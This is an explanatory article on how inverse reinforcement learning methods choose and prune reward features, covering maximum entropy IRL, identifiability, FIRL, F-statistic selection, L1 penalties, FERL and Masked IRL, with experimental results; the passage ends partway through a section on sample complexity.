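# Choosing how many reward features to use in inverse reinforcement learning

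## What is being chosen when a reward feature set is chosen?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical score for how well things are going, from a record of someone's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), an early IRL paper, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two reasons for wanting to infer the reward: to acquire a skill from an expert, and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

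In most IRL methods, a designer first lists some measurable quantities, such as speed, lane or distance to the nearest car, and the algorithm then looks only for the weight that each one should get. These quantities are called reward features. The algorithm cannot find a preference that no combination of these features can express.

### A car on a highway

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a small driving simulator that illustrates the basic terms. A car travels down a three-lane highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. At each moment it is in some state (its lane and the positions of nearby cars), and the driver picks one of five actions, which are to steer into one of the three lanes or to drive off the road on the left or the right. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to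 the next, and the reward together make up a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is the sequence of states and actions, or trajectory, that a demonstrator produces. Here, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes, giving 1,200 time steps at ten samples a second.

Their feature set had 15 members, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the closest car in its lane. The reward is a weighted sum:

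$$r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of $k$ features and $w$ is the list of weights. A feature set fixes a reward class, which is the set of reward functions that some choice of $w$ can produce. The size of the class is the number of free weights. Adding a feature gives a larger class that contains the old one, because setting the new feature's weight to zero recovers every earlier reward. A sequence of classes built this way is nested.

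The other quantity that IRL leans on is the feature expectation of a policy $\pi$, the average total of each feature over the trajectories that the policy produces:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. Because the reward is linear, the expected total reward of a policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectation have the same expected total reward under every reward in the class. Abbeel and Ng used this fact to build an algorithm that searches for a policy whose feature expectation is within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's. The expected total reward of such a policy is at most $\epsilon$ below the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are, provided their vector has length at most one. This guarantee doesn't depend on recovering the true $w$,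 and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover it.

Their results show both points. When the demonstrator avoided collisions and favoured the right lane, the learned policy also spent about 60% of its time in the right lane, and the weights looked sensible, at −0.077 for a collision and +0.032 for the right lane. In another run, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane throughout and ignored the traffic. The policy copied this well, but the weights were −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right, although a driver who never leaves the middle lane gives no evidence of preferring the left lane to the right.

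### Maximum entropy IRL

Matching feature expectations leaves many policies in play. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose. Among all probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's feature averages, take the one that is otherwise as random as possible. For an environment without chance events, that distribution has a simple form:

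$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot \phi(\xi))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi'} \exp(w \cdot \phi(\xi'))$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ is the total of each feature along the trajectory $\xi$, and $Z(w)$ is the sum over all possible trajectories that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two routes with equal reward are equally probable. A route whose total reward is one unit lower is about 2.7 times less probable, but still possible, so the model allows for a driver who sometimes makes a poor choice.

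Fitting means choosing the $w$ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature totals minus the model's expected totals. If real drivers make more left turns than the model predicts, the weight on left turns increases until the two match on average. The best-fitting weights therefore also match feature expectations, so the guarantee about equal reward still applies.

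On a road map, an algorithm can compute the normaliser by working backwards from the destination. A car moving through continuous space has too many possible trajectories to sum over, so *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead uses a limited number of generated trajectories that start where the human driver started. If a feature has the same total on every trajectory in the comparison, it cancels from the numerator and denominator of the likelihood, which then contains no information about the feature's weight. With a sampled normaliser, this can happen just because the sampler never generated a trajectory with a different total.

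When chance affects what happens next, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, multiply the formula by the probability of each transition that occurred. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that maximising the randomness of whole trajectories is the wrong aim in this case, because it also counts the randomness of the world and so favours actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes. They derive a causal version that counts only the randomness in the driver's choices, given what the driver could know at the time. The two versions are the same when there are no chance events.

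### Too few features, or too many

*Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes choosing a reward class as a trade-off between two errors.

Approximation error arises when the true reward is not in the class. For example, if a driver hates following lorries closely but the features record only speed and lane, no setting of the weights can express that dislike. Small omissions do limited damage, because Abbeel and Ng show that if some reward in the class comes within a given amount of the true one in every state, the learned policy's shortfall is at most proportional to that amount. For large omissions this guarantee is weak, and they can be hard to spot. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when the model omits relevant states,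 the learned reward can absorb the traveller's beliefs or constraints. For example, if the model omits closing times, a taxi driver who avoids a bridge because it closes at night will look like one who dislikes bridges.

Estimation error arises when limited data determine the weights poorly. Abbeel and Ng demonstrated this on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 blocks, with one feature per block. Only about a tenth of the blocks carried any reward. When the algorithm was given only the features for those blocks, it learned from fewer demonstrations than it did with all 64. The full set could also represent the true reward, but estimating its weights took more data. How fast the data requirement grows with each added feature depends on the method. Extra features also require more computation, a point Qu and colleagues stress, because many IRL algorithms have to solve the planning problem again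 each time they adjust the weights.

In a nested sequence, the larger class always fits the training demonstrations at least as well as the smaller one, because it can reproduce anything the smaller one does. A better fit to those demonstrations is therefore no evidence that the extra feature belongs.

### What more demonstrations cannot settle

Estimation error shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. But no number of demonstrations can distinguish two reward functions that induce exactly the same expert behaviour, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Weights are identifiable if enough demonstrations from the same environments would determine them. A flat direction is a change in the weights that leaves the predicted behaviour in those environments exactly the same.

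The simplest case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Maximum entropy IRL rules this out because zero weights would make all trajectories equally probable, and real drivers are not that random. Some other cases are harder to rule out.

Rescaling is the most familiar way to change a reward without changing the optimal policy. Doubling every weight, for example, keeps the ranking of trajectories the same. But it also squares the odds between any two routes under the maximum entropy model, which then predicts more consistent driving. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that a rescaled reward is equivalent to the original only if the modeller also adjusts the noise scale, the assumed amount of randomness in the choices.

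Adding a constant to the reward at every step adds the same total to all trajectories of equal length, so it cancels in the normaliser. A feature set can contain such a constant unintentionally. In the highway simulator, exactly one of the five road-position features equals 1 at any moment, so raising all five weights by the same amount changes nothing. When trajectories differ in length, though, the constant favours either shorter or longer ones. Ziebart and colleagues, who fitted their model to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, found a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads.

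Potential shaping is the least obvious case. It takes any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, and only the first and last states contribute. A designer can easily choose such a feature by accident because it sounds useful, as "distance gained towards the destination" does for a driving model. Leaving discounting aside, every completed trip from the same starting point gains the same total distance, whichever route it takes, so the feature's weight could be anything.

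In theory, shaping accounts for nearly all of the remaining ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that shaping leaves the likelihood, which the algorithm maximises, unchanged. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations from one environment with a fixed distribution of starting states identify the reward only up to shaping and changes to the reward in situations the demonstrator never reaches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that this holds "regardless of how rich the data is", and that identifying the reward more precisely requires either a convention that fixes the potential or a restriction on the form of the reward.

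A feature set is such a restriction, which is probably the most important thing about choosing one. If no combination of features in a short list amounts to shaping, the demonstrations can determine the weights. A longer list may reintroduce the flat directions. But using the short list means assuming that the demonstrator cares about nothing outside it. If that is false, more data will only settle the weights more firmly on the wrong values. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) mentions other ways to narrow the set of possible rewards, such as demonstrations from several environments or extra human feedback, and notes that these are not always available.

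### What the reward is for

How much of this matters depends on how the learned reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues state formally that ambiguity does no harm when all the rewards compatible with the data lead to the same outcome in the intended use. When choosing features, it helps to consider prediction, imitation and reuse separately.

A feature set has to meet the fewest requirements when the goal is prediction. Ziebart and colleagues forecast the routes of 25 taxi drivers over a network of more than 300,000 road segments, using 22 features that recorded miles on each type of road and turns of each kind. On trips not used for fitting, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a rule that picked the fastest route. This is not a clean comparison of feature sets, because the rule had no weights to fit. The individual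 weights hardly matter for prediction. If wide roads in a city are nearly always fast roads, then speed limit and number of lanes carry much the same information, and dropping one of them has little effect on the predictions.

The goal of imitation in the same setting is a policy with low regret, where regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy. Matching feature expectations is enough to do as well as the demonstrator, as long as the features cover what the demonstrator cares about. If the highway simulator had only its lane features, a policy could match the demonstrator's time in each lane and still hit other cars. A surplus feature is less serious than a missing one here, because it increases the amount of data needed but does not break the guarantee.

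Reusing the learned reward elsewhere is the most demanding purpose, and it is often the reason for choosing IRL. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. Copying the expert's actions teaches it to turn right at a particular junction, but not what to do at a junction the expert never visited. It can plan a route anywhere if it instead learns that the expert prefers high speed limits and few stop signs. For this to work, the features must keep their meaning in the new place and each weight must be correct. A reward based on lane count and one based on speed limit may predict the same routes in the first city, then send the robot down different streets in a town whose wide roads are slow. Gleave and Toyer note that many of the differences between rewards that fit the demonstrations change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states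 the demonstrations never showed. Even the weight on distance gained, which looks harmless, matters once some trips can end short of the destination. A learned reward is misidentified if it predicts the data well but leads to bad behaviour when a policy optimises it.

Researchers have four main tests for judging a feature set:

- Held-out likelihood measures how probable the fitted model makes demonstrations that played no part in the fitting.
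- Matching feature averages on a new task compares the demonstrator's feature expectation there with that of a policy optimised for the learned reward.
- Bayesian evidence is the probability of the demonstrations under a whole reward class, averaged over the prior on its weights.
- A transfer test optimises a policy for the learned reward in an environment that differs from the training ones, and judges how it behaves.

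## Where do candidate features come from, and how are they pruned?

These tests compare existing feature sets, so someone first has to propose the features. For a long time, designers listed them. Later methods generate candidates mechanically, ask people to teach features to the robot, or have a language model mark which measurements matter. Most of these methods also include a rule for keeping the set small.

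Nearly all of these rules work poorly when two features vary together in the demonstrations. Suppose a robot arm carries a mug past a laptop, and a person always sits next to the laptop. The mug's distance to the laptop and its distance to the person then rise and fall together in every demonstration, so either feature alone, or any mixture of the two, explains the demonstrations. A rule that uses only the demonstrations gives no good reason to keep one feature and drop the other.

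### Hand-written lists

A designer who knows the task can write down the quantities that a careful person would care about. To prune the list, the designer fits the weights with all the features, refits without each feature in turn, and deletes the one whose removal least worsens some score, such as held-out likelihood. The designer then repeats this with the shorter list until every further deletion would worsen the score by more than a chosen tolerance, which therefore determines the final number of features. Going from the 15 features of the highway simulator to one takes 119 refits. Trying every combination would take 32,767, and each refit may involve solving the planning problem many times.

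Researchers can also start with a short list of features and add to it. For example, Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023) added a feature for the unpredictability of surrounding cars to a lane-change model, which then fitted human test data better.

In the example of the laptop and the person, deleting either distance barely changes the score, because the other distance takes over its weight. A designer who tests both deletions in the same round and then deletes both features loses the preference entirely. Refitting after each deletion avoids this, but which distance remains depends on small accidents of the data. The procedure can also drop a feature that matters only in rare situations, since the score hardly changes without it. The more features a designer tries, the more likely it is that a useless one improves the score by luck.

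### Building features from components

A weighted sum of simple features can't express some ordinary preferences. For example, a driver may like to go fast, but not in the right lane. If high speed and the right lane each have their own weight, high speed adds the same reward in every lane. Expressing the preference requires a feature for the combination, and with dozens of simple features there are far too many combinations to write out.

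*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, an algorithm that builds the combinations itself. Its inputs are the demonstrations, a model of the environment, and a large collection of component features, which are simple facts about a state such as "speed is 1" or "in the middle lane". It starts with no reward features and alternates between two phases. The optimisation phase assigns each state a reward so that the demonstrated actions are optimal and the rewards stay as close as possible to values the current features can express. The fitting phase then grows a regression tree that predicts those rewards from the component features.

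Each split in the tree divides the states by one component, so all the states at a leaf satisfy the same conjunction of conditions, such as "speed is 4 and in the right lane". Each conjunction becomes a reward feature that equals 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. The number of leaves sets the size of the reward class, and components that no split uses drop out. According to the abstract of *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the features can transfer the reward to any new environment where the components are well defined.

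The highway experiments used two simulated experts. The "lawful" expert avoided driving fast in the right lane, and the "outlaw" expert avoided driving fast near police cars. Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and with maximum margin planning (MMP), which fits weights so that the demonstrated path scores higher than the alternatives by a margin. They also ran MMPBoost, a version of MMP that adds decision trees as features. It trains these trees to distinguish states on the demonstrated path from states on the path that is optimal under the current reward.

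MMPBoost cannot discard features, so the researchers also tried two variants that started with only one feature and could add the rest only through the trees. They chose the speed feature for one variant because they already knew that the other methods got speed wrong.

| Method | Lawful: wrong actions | Lawful: feature expectation distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: wrong actions | Outlaw: feature expectation distance | Outlaw: average speed |
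|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 | 0% | 0 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, starting from speed | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost, starting from lane | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
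| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

Plain MMPBoost did no better than MMP. Both produced a car that drove a short way and then slowed to speed 1. The variant that had speed as a starting feature did not capture the key behavior of either expert, since its lawful car sometimes sped in the right lane and its outlaw often sped past police cars. The distance between feature expectations, about three times FIRL's, reflects this failure better than the share of wrong actions, which was only about one percentage point higher than FIRL's.

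Levine and colleagues attribute the failure to MMPBoost comparing only two paths at a time. When there are many irrelevant components, plenty of them will separate the two paths by chance. FIRL's optimisation phase covers the entire state space, so it accounts for a new feature's effect everywhere.

That doesn't protect FIRL when components coincide in the training data. If every police car on the training road happened to be in the left lane, a split on the lane would do as well as a split on police cars, and the tree would need only one of them. FIRL can also miss a preference because of the form the preference takes. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) object in *Inducing structure in reward learning by learning features* that FIRL still needs hand-made components with integer values, doesn't suit continuous states, and works only if logical conjunctions can express the reward. A reward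 that fades smoothly with distance, for example, would need many conjunctions to approximate it in small steps.

### Polynomials of the state

A robot with continuous joint angles and velocities has no obvious list of yes-or-no facts. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generate the candidates by a formula instead. If the state $s$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, the candidates are those numbers and all their squares and pairwise products:

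$$\phi(s) = \begin{pmatrix} s \\ \mathrm{vec}(ss^\top) \end{pmatrix}$$

That makes $d + d(d+1)/2$ distinct candidates, or 14 for a state with four variables.

The argument for this choice is short. Maximum entropy IRL matches feature averages, so with these features the learned policy has the same average of $s$ and the same average of $ss^\top$ as the demonstrations. The covariance of the state is

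$$\mathrm{cov}(s) = \mathbb{E}[ss^\top] - \mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[s]^\top$$

and both terms on the right now agree, so the covariance agrees too. The policy visits states with the right mean and the right spread. It may still get the rest of the distribution wrong. A driver who passes obstacles on the left half the time and on the right half the time has the same mean as one who drives straight at them, and only the spread tells the two apart.

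For pruning, the paper starts from the maximum entropy formula. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log P(\tau \mid w) = w\cdot\phi(\tau) - \log Z(w)$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory. The normaliser is the same for all trajectories, so a feature that belongs in the reward ought to help predict how probable a trajectory is. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so Baimukashev and colleagues estimate them from the demonstrations. Their method is kernel density estimation, which counts a state as probable if many demonstrated states lie close to it. Multiplying the estimates for all the states in a trajectory gives the trajectory a score.

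The algorithm then tests each candidate on its own, by comparing the candidate's total along each trajectory with the log of that trajectory's score. The test statistic is an F-statistic. With a correlation of $\rho$ across $N$ trajectories, it is

$$F = (N-2)\,\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

so ranking by F is the same as ranking by the strength of the correlation. The candidates at the top go into the reward, and maximum entropy IRL fits their weights. The paper doesn't give a cut-off, so the final size remains a choice for the user.

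Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three standard simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm (Acrobot) above a set height. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward, with 200 trajectories for each of the first two tasks and 100 for Acrobot. Each score below is the average true reward over ten test runs, and higher is better.

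| Features in the reward | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.78 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Random selection | −846.87 | 8.41 | −499.83 |
| Hand-picked | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Selected by F-statistic | −216.84 | 454.9 | −134.64 |
| Benchmark policy trained on the true reward | −156.99 | 500 | −73.50 |

The evidence for pruning comes mostly from CartPole, where the full feature set does badly. The full set can express every reward that the selected set can, so approximation error can't be the reason. The researchers suspect noise or chance correlations, which would mean the problem is estimation error. On the other two tasks, the full and selected sets score about the same, although the selected features produced a state distribution closer to the expert's. The hand-picked features, which the researchers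 had refined by trial and error, worked on only one of the three tasks.

In a follow-up, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) kept the F-statistic and moved to simulated walking robots. They added third-order products, which brings the number of candidates to 1,139 for a 17-variable state, compared with 100 to 150 demonstrations. They based the probability estimate on pairs of consecutive states instead of treating states as independent, as before. They also mixed in trajectories from a barely trained policy, with scores drawn at random from the range of the least probable tenth of the expert trajectories. This time the algorithm explicitly keeps the top $k$ candidates, with $k$ between 10 and 20.

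| Robot | Terms kept | State variables only | Hand-made features | Selected terms | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 4,923 ± 904 | 4,991 ± 149 | 5,514 ± 204 | 6,806 ± 113 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 1,157 ± 383 | 1,233 ± 209 | 3,108 ± 296 | 4,242 ± 31 |
| Hopper | 10 | 1,222 ± 606 | 975 ± 382 | 2,110 ± 198 | 2,901 ± 16 |
| Ant | 20 | 1,681 ± 1,000 | 1,095 ± 552 | 2,236 ± 987 | 1,970 ± 938 |

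The gains on Walker2d and Hopper are large, but the Ant scores vary so much that they prove little. The selected terms also beat two adversarial methods, which train a network to tell the learner from the expert and use a reward model of 609 parameters. No experiment compared the selected terms with the full candidate set, so these results don't separate the benefit of pruning from the benefit of including products.

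With so few terms, a person can read the reward. The one for HalfCheetah has a large positive weight on forward velocity, and doubling or halving that weight made the robot run faster or slower on average. Across 150 trajectories, the learned reward correlated at 0.78 with the true one. The true reward penalises torque, which the state doesn't include, and the researchers interpret the negative weights on some joint velocities as the counterpart of that penalty. If so, those velocities are stand-ins for torque, and they would probably mislead on a robot with heavier legs, which needs more torque to move at the same speed.

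The F-statistic can discard a feature that matters if the feature never varies in the demonstrations. For example, if the expert never hits anything, the collision total is zero in every demonstration, so its correlation with anything is undefined and the feature scores nothing. The clumsy trajectories in the second paper help here if some of them contain collisions. The F-statistic can also discard features whose effects cancel. Suppose a driver likes speed and dislikes following closely, and fast trips in the data also involve close following. Each feature alone may then show no correlation with the probability of a trip, although both belong in the reward.

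Baimukashev and colleagues acknowledge that testing features one at a time ignores interactions, and reply that the IRL step accounts for them later. But that step receives only the features that passed the test. Features that move together get nearly the same F, so the test either keeps both the laptop distance and the person distance or drops both. The test can also favour a feature unrelated to preference, because states may be common for physical reasons, such as a pendulum hanging down under gravity.

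### Penalties that set weights to zero

A different approach leaves the whole list in place and makes weights expensive. Instead of maximising the average log-likelihood $L(w)$ alone, the algorithm maximises

$$L(w) - \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

An L1 penalty on the reward weights sets many of them to exactly zero, and a larger penalty coefficient $\lambda$ leaves fewer features. The designer therefore chooses $\lambda$, often by held-out likelihood, instead of choosing the number of features directly.

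In maximum entropy IRL, a feature's weight stays at zero as long as the gradient of $L$, the gap between the demonstrated and expected totals, is no bigger than $\lambda$, because moving the weight would then raise the penalty by more than it raises $L$. A feature is therefore included only if the model would otherwise miss its average by more than $\lambda$, and the final mismatch for each included feature is exactly $\lambda$. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds in a weaker form. If the true reward has weights $w^*$ on the listed features, the expected reward of the fitted behaviour differs from the demonstrated average by at most $\lambda\sum_j|w^*_j|$.

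One example is a robotic wheelchair for crowded buildings. Its depth camera measures the density, speed and direction of the people in each cell of a grid in front of the chair, along with the distance to the goal. Each measurement becomes three yes-or-no features (high, medium, low), for 12 in all. The training data came from only 17 drives of one to three minutes, and the builders used an L1 penalty to avoid overfitting. They found that pedestrians' speed had almost no effect on how the human driver steered, and guessed that this was because people in a crowd all walk at about the same speed.

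If that guess is right, the driver may still care a great deal about speed. The penalty can only detect whether speed made a difference in those drives. A wheelchair that had dropped the speed feature would treat someone running in a corridor like anyone else.

A weight can also be zero because of how the features are defined. Each of the wheelchair's measurements has three features. As with the road-position features on the highway, adding a constant to all three weights doesn't change how paths of equal length compare. The penalty depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the constant that minimizes this sum always makes the middle of the three values zero. We would therefore learn nothing about the driver from a zero weight on "medium density".

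The penalty is more dangerous when a feature tracks rare events. Suppose a model without a collision feature would hit another car in 1% of trips, while the demonstrator never does. The mismatch is 0.01, so if $\lambda$ is 0.02, the collision feature stays out, however much the demonstrator hates collisions. Units matter for the same reason. A distance in kilometres has totals a thousand times smaller than the same distance in metres, so the penalty is far more likely to remove it. Designers therefore need to put features on a common scale first.

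When two features are correlated, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different set of demonstrations can reverse the choice. Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, also learn each feature's relevance from the data, but their reward need not be a weighted sum of the features.

### Features that people teach

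Bobu and colleagues doubt that any designer can list every relevant feature in advance. They also doubt that demonstrations are a good way to find the missing ones, since a demonstration reflects a trade-off among everything the person cares about. In their method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), the person teaches each feature separately.

The person does this with a feature trace, a movement along which the feature only ever goes down. To teach "distance from the laptop", for example, the person puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable. For most features, the person supplies no numbers. A trace of 31 states, which was about the average length, gives 465 ordered pairs of states, and a small neural network $f$ learns from them using the model

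$$P(s \text{ ranks above } s') = \frac{e^{f(s)}}{e^{f(s)} + e^{f(s')}}$$

Another loss term pushes the network's output towards the same high value at the start of every trace and the same low value at the end. For a more complicated feature, the person can instead give percentages for how strongly the start and end of a trace express it. The trained network then becomes another reward feature, and ordinary IRL fits its weight.

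When the person builds a reward from scratch, the size of the set is simply the number of features the person chooses to teach. FERL also has an online mode, in which the robot already has some features and the person pushes the arm when it does something wrong. The robot then works out how much effort the push took, and the least effort that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its confidence in the feature set is

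$$\hat\beta \propto \frac{1}{\lVert a_H\rVert^2 - \lVert a_H^*\rVert^2}$$

where $a_H$ is the actual push and $a_H^*$ the most efficient one. A push that seems wasteful probably concerned something the robot has no feature for. If $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for traces of a new feature. Otherwise it adjusts the weights it has.

In the experiments, Bobu and colleagues taught six features to a seven-joint arm whose state consisted of 27 position coordinates plus the orientation of its hand. The features included distance to the table, keeping a cup upright, and a personal-space zone that reached further in front of a person than to the side. Ten traces were enough for most of the learned features to resemble the true ones across 10,000 test positions, many of them far from any trace. The hardest feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, was only roughly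 right. The researchers also had to prune each network's inputs by hand, to either positions alone or orientations alone, because chance correlations between the two spoiled the learning.

The experiments also tested whether the taught features lead to better rewards, comparing FERL with a neural network that learned a reward from demonstrations by maximum entropy IRL. In the online tests, the robot had one feature that mattered and one that didn't, and was missing a third. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data, although the network got more data points and also had access to the known features. In the tests from scratch, FERL got up to 10 traces per feature and between one and three demonstrations, while the network got 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. The two produced equally good behaviour when the true reward had a single simple feature, and FERL did better when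 it had two or three.

Those features came from experts. Bobu and colleagues also recruited 12 people, all with a technical background, to teach features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. These noisier features still did better than the network when only one feature was missing, but not when the whole reward had to be built from them. The comparison favored the network, which had expert demonstrations on the real robot, but the result still suggests that errors add up as the number of taught features grows.

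Traces can separate the laptop from the person, which the demonstrations alone cannot do. The teacher moves the arm away from the laptop in several directions, including towards the person, which breaks the correlation. The weak point is the confidence test. If the robot knows only the distance to the person and somebody pushes the arm away from the laptop beside that person, the push looks efficient, so confidence stays high and the robot raises the wrong weight without asking for a new feature. A clumsy push can instead lower confidence and trigger a request for a feature that nobody needs. FERL also has no step for removing a bad feature. Bobu and colleagues propose showing the learned feature to the teacher for approval, but leave that to future work. Some things people care about, such as comfort, are also too vague to trace with a robot arm.

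### Letting language mark what matters

Telling the robot "stay away from the laptop" is much less work than tracing. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses such instructions to decide which parts of the state a reward may depend on. Its reward is a neural network on raw state variables, so it prunes the network's inputs instead of a list of features, but the problem is much the same.

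For each demonstration and its instruction, a large language model (GPT-4o) reads the instruction and a description of the state, and returns a mask $m$ with a 1 for every relevant variable and a 0 for every irrelevant one. The obvious next step would be to delete the irrelevant variables. Masked IRL does something gentler. During training it adds random noise to one irrelevant variable at a time, and penalises the network if its reward changes:

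$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s\in\tau}\sum_j (1-m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell) - r(s\mid \ell)\,\bigr|$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction and $s^{(j)}$ is the state with noise on variable $j$. The full training loss is the usual IRL loss plus $\lambda$ times this one. The mask determines the effective size of the input, but the network can still use a masked variable, despite the penalty, if the demonstrations strongly contradict the mask.

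Some instructions, such as "stay away" with no object, are too vague to give a useful mask. For these, another model (GPT-5) compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and completes the instruction with whatever would explain the detour.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on a robot arm handing over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person, with 19 state variables. Simulated users could like, dislike or ignore each of five features, giving 242 different preferences. The researchers measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two unseen trajectories. A network that got the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well, and one with variables deleted outright needed up to a third more. When the masks came from the language model, deletion did poorly and got worse with more demonstrations, presumably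 because more data can't restore a deleted variable.

The masks' precision and recall show which mistakes to expect. Precision is the share of the variables a mask keeps that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant variables that it keeps.

| Instructions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by the model | 0.705 | 0.882 |

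With clear instructions, the model never dropped a variable that mattered, and about one in five of those it kept was superfluous. Keeping an extra variable is the safer error, since the network can still learn from demonstrations to ignore it. With vague instructions, the model lost roughly a tenth of the relevant variables. Clarification improved precision, but recall fell slightly, by about the size of the error bars, although Hwang and colleagues say that every measure improved.

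Two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm by guiding it by hand. With this data, Masked IRL had 44.8% less regret than the network without masks, and 59.4% less when the masks were perfect. The test used the learned reward only to choose among recorded trajectories, so it did not check whether a planner would find strange behaviour that the reward scores too highly.

Like tracing, language avoids the problem of features that move together, because the word "laptop" refers to the laptop wherever the person sat. But it depends on what people mention. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask by the paper's standard keeps the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop and discards the rest, including the tilt of the mug, even though most people would also want the coffee to stay in the mug. The simulated users couldn't have this problem, because their instructions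 were generated from their true preferences and anything they left out didn't matter to them. Real users leave out things that seem too obvious to say, and a mask would train the reward to ignore those things.

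## How many features can a set of demonstrations support?

Most pruning methods require the user to choose a cut-off, such as a number of terms, a penalty coefficient or a tolerance. A sensible cut-off depends on how many demonstrations there are, because every extra weight must be estimated from the same data. According to statistical theory, estimating each weight adds to the expected error, and under ideal conditions it adds the same amount for every feature.

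### The price of one more weight

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, works out this price for a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ features, fitted to $n$ demonstrated trajectories. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories, $P_E$, and the fitted model's:

$$D(\hat w) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P_E}\left[\ln P_E(\xi) - \ln P(\xi\mid \hat w)\right]$$

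This is how much lower a new trajectory's log-probability is, on average, under the model than under the true distribution, measured in nats. A difference of one nat means that the true distribution gives a typical trajectory about 2.7 times as much probability as the model does.

This loss combines approximation error and estimation error. Suppose the demonstrator's behaviour really does follow from some reward in the class, and nothing in the environment happens by chance. The expected loss from estimation is then, for large $n$,

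$$\mathbb{E}[D(\hat w)] - D(w^*) \approx \frac{d}{2n}$$

where $w^*$ is the best weight vector in the class. With 100 demonstrations, 10 features cost 0.05 nats per new trajectory and 20 features cost 0.10. In other words, the fitted model gives a typical new trajectory about 5% or 10% less probability than the best weights would.

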